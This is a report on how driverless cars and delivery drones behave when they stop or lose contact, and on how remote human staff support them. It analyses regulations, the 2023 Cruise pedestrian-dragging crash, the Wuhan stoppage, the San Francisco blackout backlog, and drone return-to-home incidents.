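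Some details of the fallback remain unsettled. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stating explicitly that an ADSF-1 vehicle must stop by itself if there is too little time for a safe handover. Drafters had earlier removed an explanation of how the fallback might differ between the two kinds of feature because the working group had not fully explored the question, according to *ADS* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts WP.29.

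Neither set of rules is automatically law everywhere. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the June vote.

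Countries in the 1998 agreement behind Global Technical Regulation 26 are expected to start a domestic process for adopting all or part of the regulation. If a country finds it cannot, it explains why in writing, according to the NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not copy the text into its own rules, though the text could influence US regulators. China has told the drafters that its national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

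#### Two gaps that critics found

In April 2026, WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, counted 19 references to remote functions in the draft of Regulation 185. The draft defined only one of these functions, "remote termination", which means disabling a driving feature from a distance. WMG asked for definitions that distinguish monitoring, assistance and intervention, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of regulatory documents. The missing definitions matter for staffing because these tasks differ so much in cost.

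The adopted text does not seem to have solved the problem. The final changes before the vote mostly concerned numbering and wording, with some amendments to the fallback and data-recording requirements, and the GlobalAutoRegs summary mentions no new remote definitions. In October, the United Kingdom was still proposing that countries agree on four categories: termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. It also suggested possible requirements for what a vehicle should do when expected remote support is unavailable (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Such a requirement would directly address cases where a company has too few staff to respond when its cars need help.

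SAE International found a gap in the reporting duties. Manufacturers must report when a vehicle needs to reach a mitigated risk condition and fails, but this requirement does not cover stops in unsafe places or conflicts with other traffic during a stop. SAE's *ADS* (2026) adds that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place.

Drafters took up the matter in July while preparing guidance on interpreting the rules. They added an example in which a vehicle does not reach a safe state in the way its manufacturer's safety case describes. They removed a passage about the choice of stopping place and postponed deciding what to do when that choice may have contributed to a collision before the vehicle moved again.

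A manufacturer's own documents therefore strongly influence whether a stop counts as a failure. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists stopping in a lane as a possible outcome, along with stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and finding a parking space. If a safety case accepts lane stops, a car that halts in a lane just past a blind bend may have achieved its mitigated risk condition. Other reporting duties could still cover a collision there, but a near miss might go unrecorded.

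The guidance is not final either. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) listed it on WP.29's agenda for November 2026, with a possible vote in March 2027. A new working group will take up remote assistance and mitigated risk conditions at its first meeting, planned for 7 to 11 December 2026. It has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

### California's rules for remote staff

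The United States has no comparable federal regulation of automated driving, so regulation is largely left to the states. California approved new rules on 28 April 2026, some effective immediately and others in stages. The *Order to Adopt* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles distinguishes remote assistants, who advise a vehicle or give it a new goal, from remote drivers, who brake, steer or accelerate in real time.

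Remote drivers must meet many more requirements under the testing rules. The company must name them to the department, and each needs a permit and three years with a valid licence. They must not have caused a crash involving injury or death in that time, and the department also checks for recent traffic violations and for drink- or drug-driving convictions in the past ten years. The company must assess how fatigue could affect their work. Remote drivers of heavy trucks also have limits on their working hours and must undergo drug and alcohol testing.

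A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence, training, and certification for each type of request they answer. The rules do not require a Californian or American licence, so the Philippine licences of Waymo's overseas staff could apparently qualify. These requirements are lighter than those for remote driving, which gives a company a reason to design its service around advice instead. Tesla's remote driving would face the stricter requirements.

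Assistants must still be able to bring a car to a controlled stop, keep it there, and move it as emergency officials direct. When a truck has no driver present, an assistant or remote driver may have to follow a detour. The company can use an alternate route only if safety requires the truck to keep moving. The rule explicitly excludes commercial reasons for continuing, which is rare among vehicle rules.

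Other duties concern the people who encounter a stopped car. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) examines incidents in which police, firefighters or ambulance crews seem to have had to step in, either to reach remote staff or to disable the car's self-driving. Public employees then do part of the work that the company no longer pays a driver to do. California now requires companies to provide a two-way link to first responders and answer their calls within 30 seconds. It also requires access to a manual override, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

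Local emergency officials can order a company's whole fleet out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, and no others may enter. The company can send that instruction to many cars at once, so it needs little extra staff unless some get stuck.

Companies must also report immobilised vehicles. A driverless car counts as immobilised only if it has stopped in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then leaves on a remote assistant's advice does not appear to count. The figures will therefore be a better measure of how often advice failed to free a car than of how long cars blocked the road. They will still include some badly placed stops that the UN reporting rule could miss.

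### Who has to be there, and how many

The rules differ most in whether they require a person at all once the car can stop by itself.

| Rules | Human role they fix | What they leave to the company |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | An available driver in the seat | Any remote support |
| EU 2022/1426 | None outside the vehicle | Whether to have a remote operator, and how many |
| Germany | A technical supervisor for each vehicle | How many vehicles each supervisor handles |
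| UK Act of 2024 | A user-in-charge, or a licensed operator responsible for the journey | Staffing, within future licensing rules |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | A fallback user for ADSF-1 features | Most arrangements for remote support |
| California | Qualified people for any remote assistance or driving, and an answer to first responders | How many people are on duty |

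None of these rules sets a minimum number of staff per vehicle. California's testing rules come closest, requiring a company to describe how it decides how many assistants must be available. The company must also report its average and maximum communication delays in its safety case. The department therefore gets some of the staffing information that Senator Markey sought.

A fixed ratio, such as one person for every 20 cars, might require too many people when the software seldom needs help and far too few when a single event stops hundreds of cars. A time limit for answering adjusts to demand, and anyone can estimate the staffing it requires. Suppose calls from first responders last three minutes on average and a company wants to answer 95% of them within 30 seconds. By a standard queueing formula, one person on duty could meet that target for only about one call an hour, while ten people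 sharing the line could meet it for about 120. Sharing the work therefore favours large companies, as it does with requests from cars.

California's 30-second limit, however, applies to people calling the company, not to requests from the cars. None of the rules described here sets a specific time limit for remote staff to answer a car. A company can therefore meet the limit for first responders while its cars wait much longer for advice, or it can reduce the wait by programming the cars to ask less often. If the result endangers the public, California can restrict fleet size, which raises the number of staff per car without requiring the company to hire anyone.

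## The Cruise crash of October 2023: harm done by the fallback

Cruise's driverless cars drew complaints almost from the start of their San Francisco service in summer 2022, often because they got stranded in the street, according to Smart Cities Dive. A car can avoid blocking traffic by pulling out of the lane after a fault or a crash. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car using this fallback dragged an injured woman about 20 feet.

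Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's redacted. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the reports' timelines and advised readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

### From the first collision to the final stop

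At about 9:29 pm, the Cruise car was waiting at a red light with nobody inside, and a Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the next lane. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman then entered the crossing against the pedestrian signal. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
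|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
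| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with her underneath | up to 7.7 mph |
| within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car | moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent concluded that a human driver in the Cruise car's position would probably have hit the woman too. To miss her completely, the car had to start braking the moment she landed, and it started half a second later. Koopman is more critical of what the car did before it hit her. He points out that it accelerated the whole time she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. He also notes that the software did not treat the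 collision in the next lane as a warning.

Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have felt the impact and would not have made the second movement without first finding out what had happened.

### Why the car moved again

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many collisions and to stay where they were after others. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on who or what the car had hit, where on the car the impact came, and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is normally safer, since another driver may run into a car stopped in a traffic lane, and an ambulance may not be able to get past it. But if someone is under the car, pulling over is much more dangerous than staying put.

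The software had stopped reliably recognising the woman as a pedestrian before the impact, but Exponent found that this did not affect how the car responded, because after a collision the system treated every object that was not a motor vehicle as a possible person. The error was in locating the impact, which the system did by checking where its sensors had last tracked the object. She was lying low and close to the car, and the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The system therefore recorded a side impact. It would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane.

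The car was already in the outermost lane and should have counted as having arrived, but the digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the car set off to find a better place to stop. Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or of a software fault in the usual sense.

The fallback thus relied on the same tracking that had just failed. A backup adds much less safety when it shares a fault with the system it backs up. Suppose tracking misplaces the victim in one collision out of 1,000, and the fallback makes a dangerous choice in one out of 100 for unrelated reasons. Both would fail together in one collision out of 100,000. If the fallback instead chooses its response using the misplaced position, both would fail together in nearly one out of 1,000.

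The car eventually stopped because the woman's body resisted its movement and one rear wheel turned out of step with the others, which put the car into a degraded state, Cruise's term for operating with a detected malfunction. The software still had not registered that anyone was underneath. Without the wheel mismatch, the car could have kept driving for up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop, according to the Quinn Emanuel report in Cruise's filing.

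### What the remote staff saw

The car sent a three-second video of the collision to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona within seconds, and staff there had live pictures and sound within five seconds of the impact. One operator later described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and hearing the bumps. Another saw that the car was already pulling over. These accounts come from an internal interviewer's notes. Quinn Emanuel could not question either operator, because one declined and the other did not reply.

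Cruise told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the car had decided on its own to move, and that remote staff gave no input until after the final stop. They would have had to act within the roughly one-twentieth of a second that the car stood still to prevent the movement. That is shorter than the link delay May Mobility reported to Markey.

News of what the operators had seen then reached their colleagues very slowly. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team rated it a minor collision. At 3:45 am, an engineer who had worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had dragged the pedestrian sent the team's first company-wide message about it. Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise had called the emergency services, though a bystander had done so two minutes after the crash. A driver in the car could have made that call and looked under the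 vehicle.

### The recall and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Chief executive Vogt and his chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event, and cited the cars' overall safety record. The cars kept running for another three weeks.

Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems on 7 November. It had spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to see whether the same thing could happen again, and found a risk when a car hits someone low on the ground in its path. Cruise said that with the updated software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The update improved how the software chooses between pulling over and staying put, but the recall report mentions no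 new step in which a person approves the movement.

By then the cars were already off the road. California's DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of how the car had behaved and partly because Cruise had not told the DMV about the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October. In meetings that day, Cruise played or tried to play the full video for officials, usually over a poor internet connection, and waited for them to ask about it. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead them, but called the approach fundamentally flawed. Cruise also left the dragging out of two early reports to the NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator.

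Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned, and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff in December 2023. In 2024, Cruise received penalties of $112,500 from the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million from the NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine in an agreement with the Justice Department. All three were for what Cruise had told the authorities or left out, not for the pullover itself. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash had already set Cruise back a year, but General Motors might have made the same decision without it.

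### Would a human check have helped?

An operator who tried to interrupt the pullover would have achieved little. Exponent cites two to three seconds as a typical reaction time for drivers who meet an unexpected hazard at night. An operator who connected at five seconds and reacted that quickly would have acted at seven or eight seconds, when the car was already slowing down. They would probably have needed longer, because they were joining mid-event. If the car had continued for the full 100 feet at 7.7 mph, the same operator could have stopped it after roughly 60 to 70 feet, provided they had a control to do so.

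Requiring approval before the car moved is far more promising. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision is justified, even under public pressure to clear the road, and that no car should move until the position of everyone nearby is known, including anyone who may be underneath. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Remote staff were available, and Cruise told CNBC that it answered more than 98% of remote sessions within three seconds, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*.

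A remote operator might not have given the right answer. The woman's lower legs were visible in the left-hand camera throughout, so an operator could have seen them even though the tracking software failed to use that evidence. But according to Cruise's notes for its meeting with the NHTSA, remote assistance labelled the crash a "minor collision", for which a pullover was the permissible response. An operator who thought of the crash that way might have approved the movement, much as a remote worker wrongly cleared a Waymo car to pass a school bus in Austin. A question such as "can you see where the pedestrian is?" would be safer than "is it OK to proceed?", because the operator has to look for her before answering.

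Waiting would have had no downside in this case. Emergency crews arrived after eight minutes and asked the remote staff to keep the car in place, and Cruise did not get it back to its facility until 1:30 am. In an ordinary minor collision, waiting would block a lane that the car could have cleared sooner.

Even so, the checks would block lanes for little time in total. Suppose that a robotaxi detects a collision once every 50,000 miles and that each check takes two minutes. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, would make 80 such stops a week and block lanes for 2 hours and 40 minutes in total across all its cities. The checks would add little to the remote staff's work, since Cruise's cars already requested help every four to five miles, or at least 10,000 times in 50,000 miles. Koopman also thinks that a safety driver in the car would have prevented the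 dragging, but at $2 a mile, a driver costs $100,000 over 50,000 miles.

The Waymo car in the Santa Monica collision waited in its lane for a remote worker's directions, so waiting is workable on city streets. The case for waiting is weaker if the car cannot reach anyone, or if it is on a freeway, where two minutes in a traffic lane could easily cause a second crash.

### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

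Baidu's robotaxi service in Wuhan, China, had that second problem on the evening of 31 March 2026. About 80 to 100 of its cars stopped on main roads, including two ring roads; the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives the number as 100 or more. Several drivers rear-ended the stopped cars, though police reported no injuries. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until the traffic police came. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered the cars' minimal risk stop.

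Another passenger saw a message on his screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button and reached customer service, who blamed a network fault and told him he could get out, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan and reopened it in August, but only in outlying districts. By early September it had not published the cause. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months and resumed in July.

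If the cars stopped because they lost their connection, this fallback also depended on what had failed, since remote staff needed that connection to get them moving again. The remedy is nearly the opposite of the one for Cruise. The Cruise car should have stayed still, because hitting someone was a reason to doubt that it was perceiving the road correctly. A car that has lost only its connection can still detect its surroundings, and could usually drive itself to the kerb.

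A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June 2026, takes this approach. If communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must respond reasonably using its own systems and may not leave the problem to remote staff, 凤凰网 reports.

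## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: too many requests for help

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but at some junctions they first waited for remote staff to confirm that they could go. By early evening, requests for confirmation were arriving faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood still in traffic lanes and the middle of junctions.

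Waymo (2026) described the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 3 pm, the company began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose well above normal and responses slowed. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or return them to their depots. It reopened the next day, except where the power was still off.

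*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the first fire crew to reach the substation, at 2:20 pm, had to move a Waymo car to make room for other units. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm came upon a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire, and a stalled car held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

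Emergency dispatchers had a hotline for asking Waymo to move its cars. During the blackout, they called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie also phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response. California's 2026 rules require an answer within 30 seconds.

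### Counting the stalled cars

Officials and reporters gave very different numbers for the stalled cars, mostly because they counted different things. In its summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Local News Matters also gave that figure as the number of vehicles. Waymo's filing, however, gives it as the number of stops, and one car could stop several times.

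| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that drove in the outage area between noon and 11 pm |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more by those cars |
| At least 63 | Times someone had to retrieve a car |
| 42 | Separate incidents that people reported to the city between 2 pm and midnight |
| At least 4 | Incidents in which first responders moved a car |

Waymo supplied the first two figures, and city agencies supplied the rest. The 829 cars averaged nearly two long stops each. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That leaves at most 63 retrievals, which agrees with the transportation authority's figure. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of only two cars that first responders had moved. SFMTA counted four, but thinks that is probably too low because emergency workers had more urgent things to do than keep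 records. For comparison, it found six reported incidents on the previous Saturday.

These figures do not show how long the cars blocked the road, and Waymo declined to tell the hearing. At two minutes each, 1,593 stops come to 53 hours, but the real total could be much higher. The count also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made only about one for every 4.4 signals they crossed.

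Waymo at first refused to release any numbers on stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published them voluntarily three weeks later.

### How a backlog grows

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly cars can pile up. Suppose that 70 remote staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 140 a minute. If 200 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, reaching 600 cars after ten minutes. A new request then waits 600/140, or about 4.3 minutes, before anyone starts on it. The wait passes two minutes, the threshold in Waymo's count of stops, less than five minutes after the surge begins.

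The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fall to 100 a minute after those ten minutes, the backlog shrinks by only 40 a minute and takes another 15 minutes to clear.

In a real fleet, the queue's growth would slow because a waiting car does not reach any new junctions. Suppose 829 moving cars send 200 requests a minute. The queue levels off once about 250 have stopped, because the other 580 send only 140 requests a minute, which staff can answer. But staff may take longer to answer each request when junctions are crowded. If they take 60 seconds instead of 30, the queue levels off at about 540 stopped cars.

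Waymo's staff probably faced a smaller surge than the one in the example. If the cars had made all 7,000 crossings in one hour and sent a request at each, staff would have received about 117 requests a minute. Seventy people taking 30 seconds per request could have kept up. Perhaps fewer people were available that evening, or the answers took much longer, or the system assigned requests badly. Cars in other cities also needed help, as did cars in San Francisco that were stuck for other reasons.

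In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, suspected that the requests were handled badly. He had noticed that companies across the industry lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many to answer. He was also struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, since clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. This could be difficult with a system that treats each car as independent.

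One San Francisco resident saw five Waymo cars crowding the junction outside his home. If five cars are stuck in a line and staff answer the last one first, it can't move because the cars ahead still block it. By the time the first car gets its answer, traffic may have changed and the last car may need a new answer. Staff would then have spent time on the last car's first request without freeing a car.

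Smith offered this as speculation, and also suggested that the blackout might have cut the cars' wireless connection or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Several experts told Axios they suspected a lost connection. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits the sorting problem better. The company told the March hearing that it had since created a kind of triage system for operational problems.

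Smith also questions whether a car that waits like this counts as fully driverless. He argues that if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 may be a better description than Level 4, because the car has not reached a safe state by itself.

### Why staffing for average demand fails

A large fleet normally needs proportionally fewer spare staff than a small one, because its cars run into trouble at different times. If staff are handling 100 requests at once on average, that number typically varies by about 10, the square root of 100. A staff of 120 can therefore answer nearly every request immediately. With four times as many cars, the average rises to 400 but the typical variation rises only to 20, so 440 staff are enough.

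This advantage of size disappears in a blackout, because many cars need help for the same reason. If 300 cars reach dark junctions and request help at the same moment, the company needs 300 free staff to answer them all immediately. With four times as many cars, it needs 1,200.

*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* proves a general version of this result. When requests arrive in large batches, the number of spare staff has to grow in direct proportion to the batch size, or some requests will almost certainly have to wait. This can happen even if staff are idle much of the time, so a low average workload is poor evidence that a company is ready for a surge. The proof assumes that each batch arrives all at once, so it applies only roughly to San Francisco, where the requests came in over an hour or more.

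Waymo's figure of 43 cars per person on duty describes ordinary operation, so it is a poor guide to how the company would cope with a blackout. Growth makes the problem worse, because a denser fleet has more cars in any district that loses power.

### The remedies Waymo had, and the ones it chose

Waymo could have hired more staff. In the invented example, keeping up with 200 requests a minute takes 100 people instead of 70. At $30 an hour, keeping the extra 30 on duty around the clock would cost about $7.9 million a year, and on most days they would have little to do. Training other employees and calling them in during an emergency would be cheaper. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Cummings, who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations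 and make sure that companies have a backup for catastrophic failures.

Another remedy was to take the cars off the road sooner. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the jams an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble, which would have cost it some fares on a busy Saturday.

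A suspension does not clear the streets immediately, so its timing matters. Cars returning to a depot still have to cross dark junctions and may send more requests for help on the way. The city received most of its incident reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. A suspension at 3 pm, when Waymo was already calling some cars back, would have given the cars two hours to return before the backlog began.

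Waymo could also have someone confirm once that a whole district has lost power, then tell every car there to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Finally, it could lower how certain each car must be to go ahead without requesting help.

Waymo mostly chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. An internal alert also warns the company when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, so that it can respond sooner. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain, who said at the March hearing that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also improved the training of its hotline staff, but would not tell the hearing when it would have enough capacity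 to respond faster.

Waymo described the change as refining its early, precautionary checks "to match our current scale", and said the checks had worked well in smaller outages. Its argument rests partly on experience, since the cars had driven over 100 million miles by then and the company maintains that they recognised dead signals confidently in the vast majority of situations. But fleet size affects only how much the checks cost and how long the cars wait, not the chance that a particular car is wrong about a particular junction.

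There is still a good case for fewer checks during a blackout. When staff are overloaded, each request for help delays other cars as well as the one that sent it, and a waiting car can hold up an ambulance. So it makes sense for a car to go ahead with somewhat less certainty than it would need on a quiet day.

The cars lose a human check of each junction. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions on 20 December, and a car cannot determine from a district-wide outage notice whether an officer is standing in front of it. *When Stopping Fails* includes reports from a 2024 hearing that driverless cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. Both hazards are more likely in a blackout. One of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 also concerned manual traffic control.

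Waymo has not published how often staff stopped a car from making a bad crossing at a dark signal. If they almost never did, the company has given up very little. The district-wide decision also brings a new risk, because one mistake can affect every car in the area, while a wrong answer to a single request usually affects one car.

Cummings and Koopman both think companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge, but Cummings told Axios that it was "not an edge case", since California often loses power. Koopman worries more about an earthquake and suggests that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials. San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

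### A wrong answer in Austin

More staff would have shortened the wait in San Francisco, but they would sometimes have given wrong answers. On 12 January 2026, a remote worker mistakenly sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin.

The morning was clear, and the road had five lanes and no central divider. The empty Waymo car had approached the bus from the opposite direction and stopped. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed on the Waymo car's side of the road. After the remote agent answered incorrectly, the Waymo car drove on, and the vehicle behind it followed.

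Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, so their human drivers did no better than the remote agent. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause (investigation HWY26FH007). It is also examining similar incidents, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on 25 March.

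A human check reduces errors only if people are right more often than the software in the cases it sends them. Suppose the cars send 1,000 requests and would have made 50 mistakes by themselves. If staff get 20 answers wrong and the cars always follow the staff's answers, the check prevents a net 30 mistakes. If better software would have made only 10 mistakes, the same check adds 10. A useful check can therefore become harmful as the software improves, which is an argument for removing it at dark signals. To know whether this has happened, Waymo would have to compare the error rates of its staff and its software for each type of request.

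Telling a car to stay behind a school bus that has already switched off its signals delays the car by a few seconds, but telling it to pass a bus with active signals can kill a child. A company could require a second person to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each person is wrong 2% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong once in 2,500 cases. In Austin, this rule would have made one car wait slightly longer. Requiring a second person to agree at the dark signals in San Francisco would have doubled the staff's work when they were already too slow.

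### Fireworks and a flood

No later blackout of similar size seems to have tested Waymo's new policy, but groups of its cars have since got stuck in San Francisco for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks show trapped dozens of them near the Presidio, a large park. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. Fewer confirmation requests would not have helped those cars.

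On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had reduced its fleet in advance because of the forecast, and it paused service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. This is close to the early withdrawal that Koopman had recommended. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A storm gives more warning than a substation fire, so this response does not show that Waymo would act as quickly in another blackout.

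The public might learn little about the new policy even from another blackout. A drop in long stops would show that the cars were waiting less, but the public would also need a record of the crossings that went wrong to judge whether the cars were crossing safely. Waymo already reports its long stops to the state every quarter but claims that the figures are confidential. San Francisco wants the number, length and location of the stops for its emergency planning, and has asked the commission to reject that claim.

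## Delivery drones and pavement robots: return to base and one operator for many machines

A driverless car that needs help can usually stop and wait, but a drone that hovers for long drains the battery it needs to get home. If its radio link has failed, it cannot receive instructions either. Manufacturers therefore program drones to finish a flight without human help. This also lets one pilot supervise many aircraft, since a drone left unattended for a while can still land in a planned way.

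### Losing the link, the battery or the position

A drone often loses its link for a moment, for instance behind a building, so the autopilot waits a set time before reacting. If the signal does not return, the drone typically climbs to a preset height, flies straight back to where it took off, and lands. With ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, the drone by default climbs to 15 metres unless it is already higher, and hovers over the take-off point for five seconds before descending. If a fixed-wing drone cannot hover, it circles instead. If the link recovers on the way, the pilot can usually take over again.

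When the battery runs low, the drone turns back early or diverts to a closer landing site. If it can reach neither, it lands where it is. Uncertainty about position is harder to deal with because the drone needs its position to fly home. It may hold its height and drift, navigate by camera, descend on the spot, or hand control to a pilot.

Engineers and operators make most of these choices before take-off, and each choice depends on an assumption about the flight:

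| Problem | Chosen before the flight | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Waiting time, return height, home point | Nothing stands in the way at that height |
| Low battery | Energy reserve, alternative landing sites | The wind will not get much stronger |
| Almost empty battery | The level that forces a landing | The ground below is clear |
| Uncertain position | Which sensors to trust, and when to land | The drone will not drift far, or someone can fly it |

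A return height of 15 metres clears a two-storey house but not a tall tree or a crane. A higher setting clears more obstacles but brings the drone closer to helicopters and usually into stronger wind.

Wind can make a drone's return flight take much more energy than its flight out. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second through the air, with a tailwind of 6 metres per second, covers 3 km in 143 seconds. On the way back, the same wind slows it to 9 metres per second over the ground, and the trip takes 333 seconds. If the drone had kept only as much energy for the return as it used going out, it would come down less than halfway home. Many drones therefore keep recalculating how much energy the return will take.

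Wind matters even more if the drone can no longer determine its position. Descending from 60 metres at 2 metres per second takes 30 seconds. In that time, the same 6-metre-per-second wind could carry a drone that cannot sense its own drift 180 metres.

Fleets have a further problem because automatic returns are usually planned for one drone at a time. If a phone network fails and 20 drones reach a depot together, and each occupies the only landing pad for a minute, the last one has to wait in the air for 19 minutes. Some would have to land elsewhere.

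### Returns and landings that went wrong

On 21 September 2017, a DJI Phantom 4 drone hit a US Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island, New York. The drone's pilot was about 2.5 miles away and could not see it. According to the NTSB, he had pressed the return button shortly before the collision, and when the drone did not return he assumed it had come down in the water. He learned of the collision when investigators contacted him. The helicopter landed safely with a damaged rotor blade.

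The NTSB blamed the pilot's decision to fly the drone out of sight. The return function worked as designed up to the impact, but the drone had no means of avoiding a fast helicopter on its way home, and the pilot, the only person responsible for looking out for one, was too far away to do so.

An automatic landing can also do harm if the drone comes down in the wrong place. In September 2022, a drone operated by Wing, Alphabet's delivery company, made what Wing called a precautionary controlled landing near Brisbane, Australia. Landing early was probably the cautious choice for the drone, but it came to rest on a power line, and more than 2,000 customers lost electricity.

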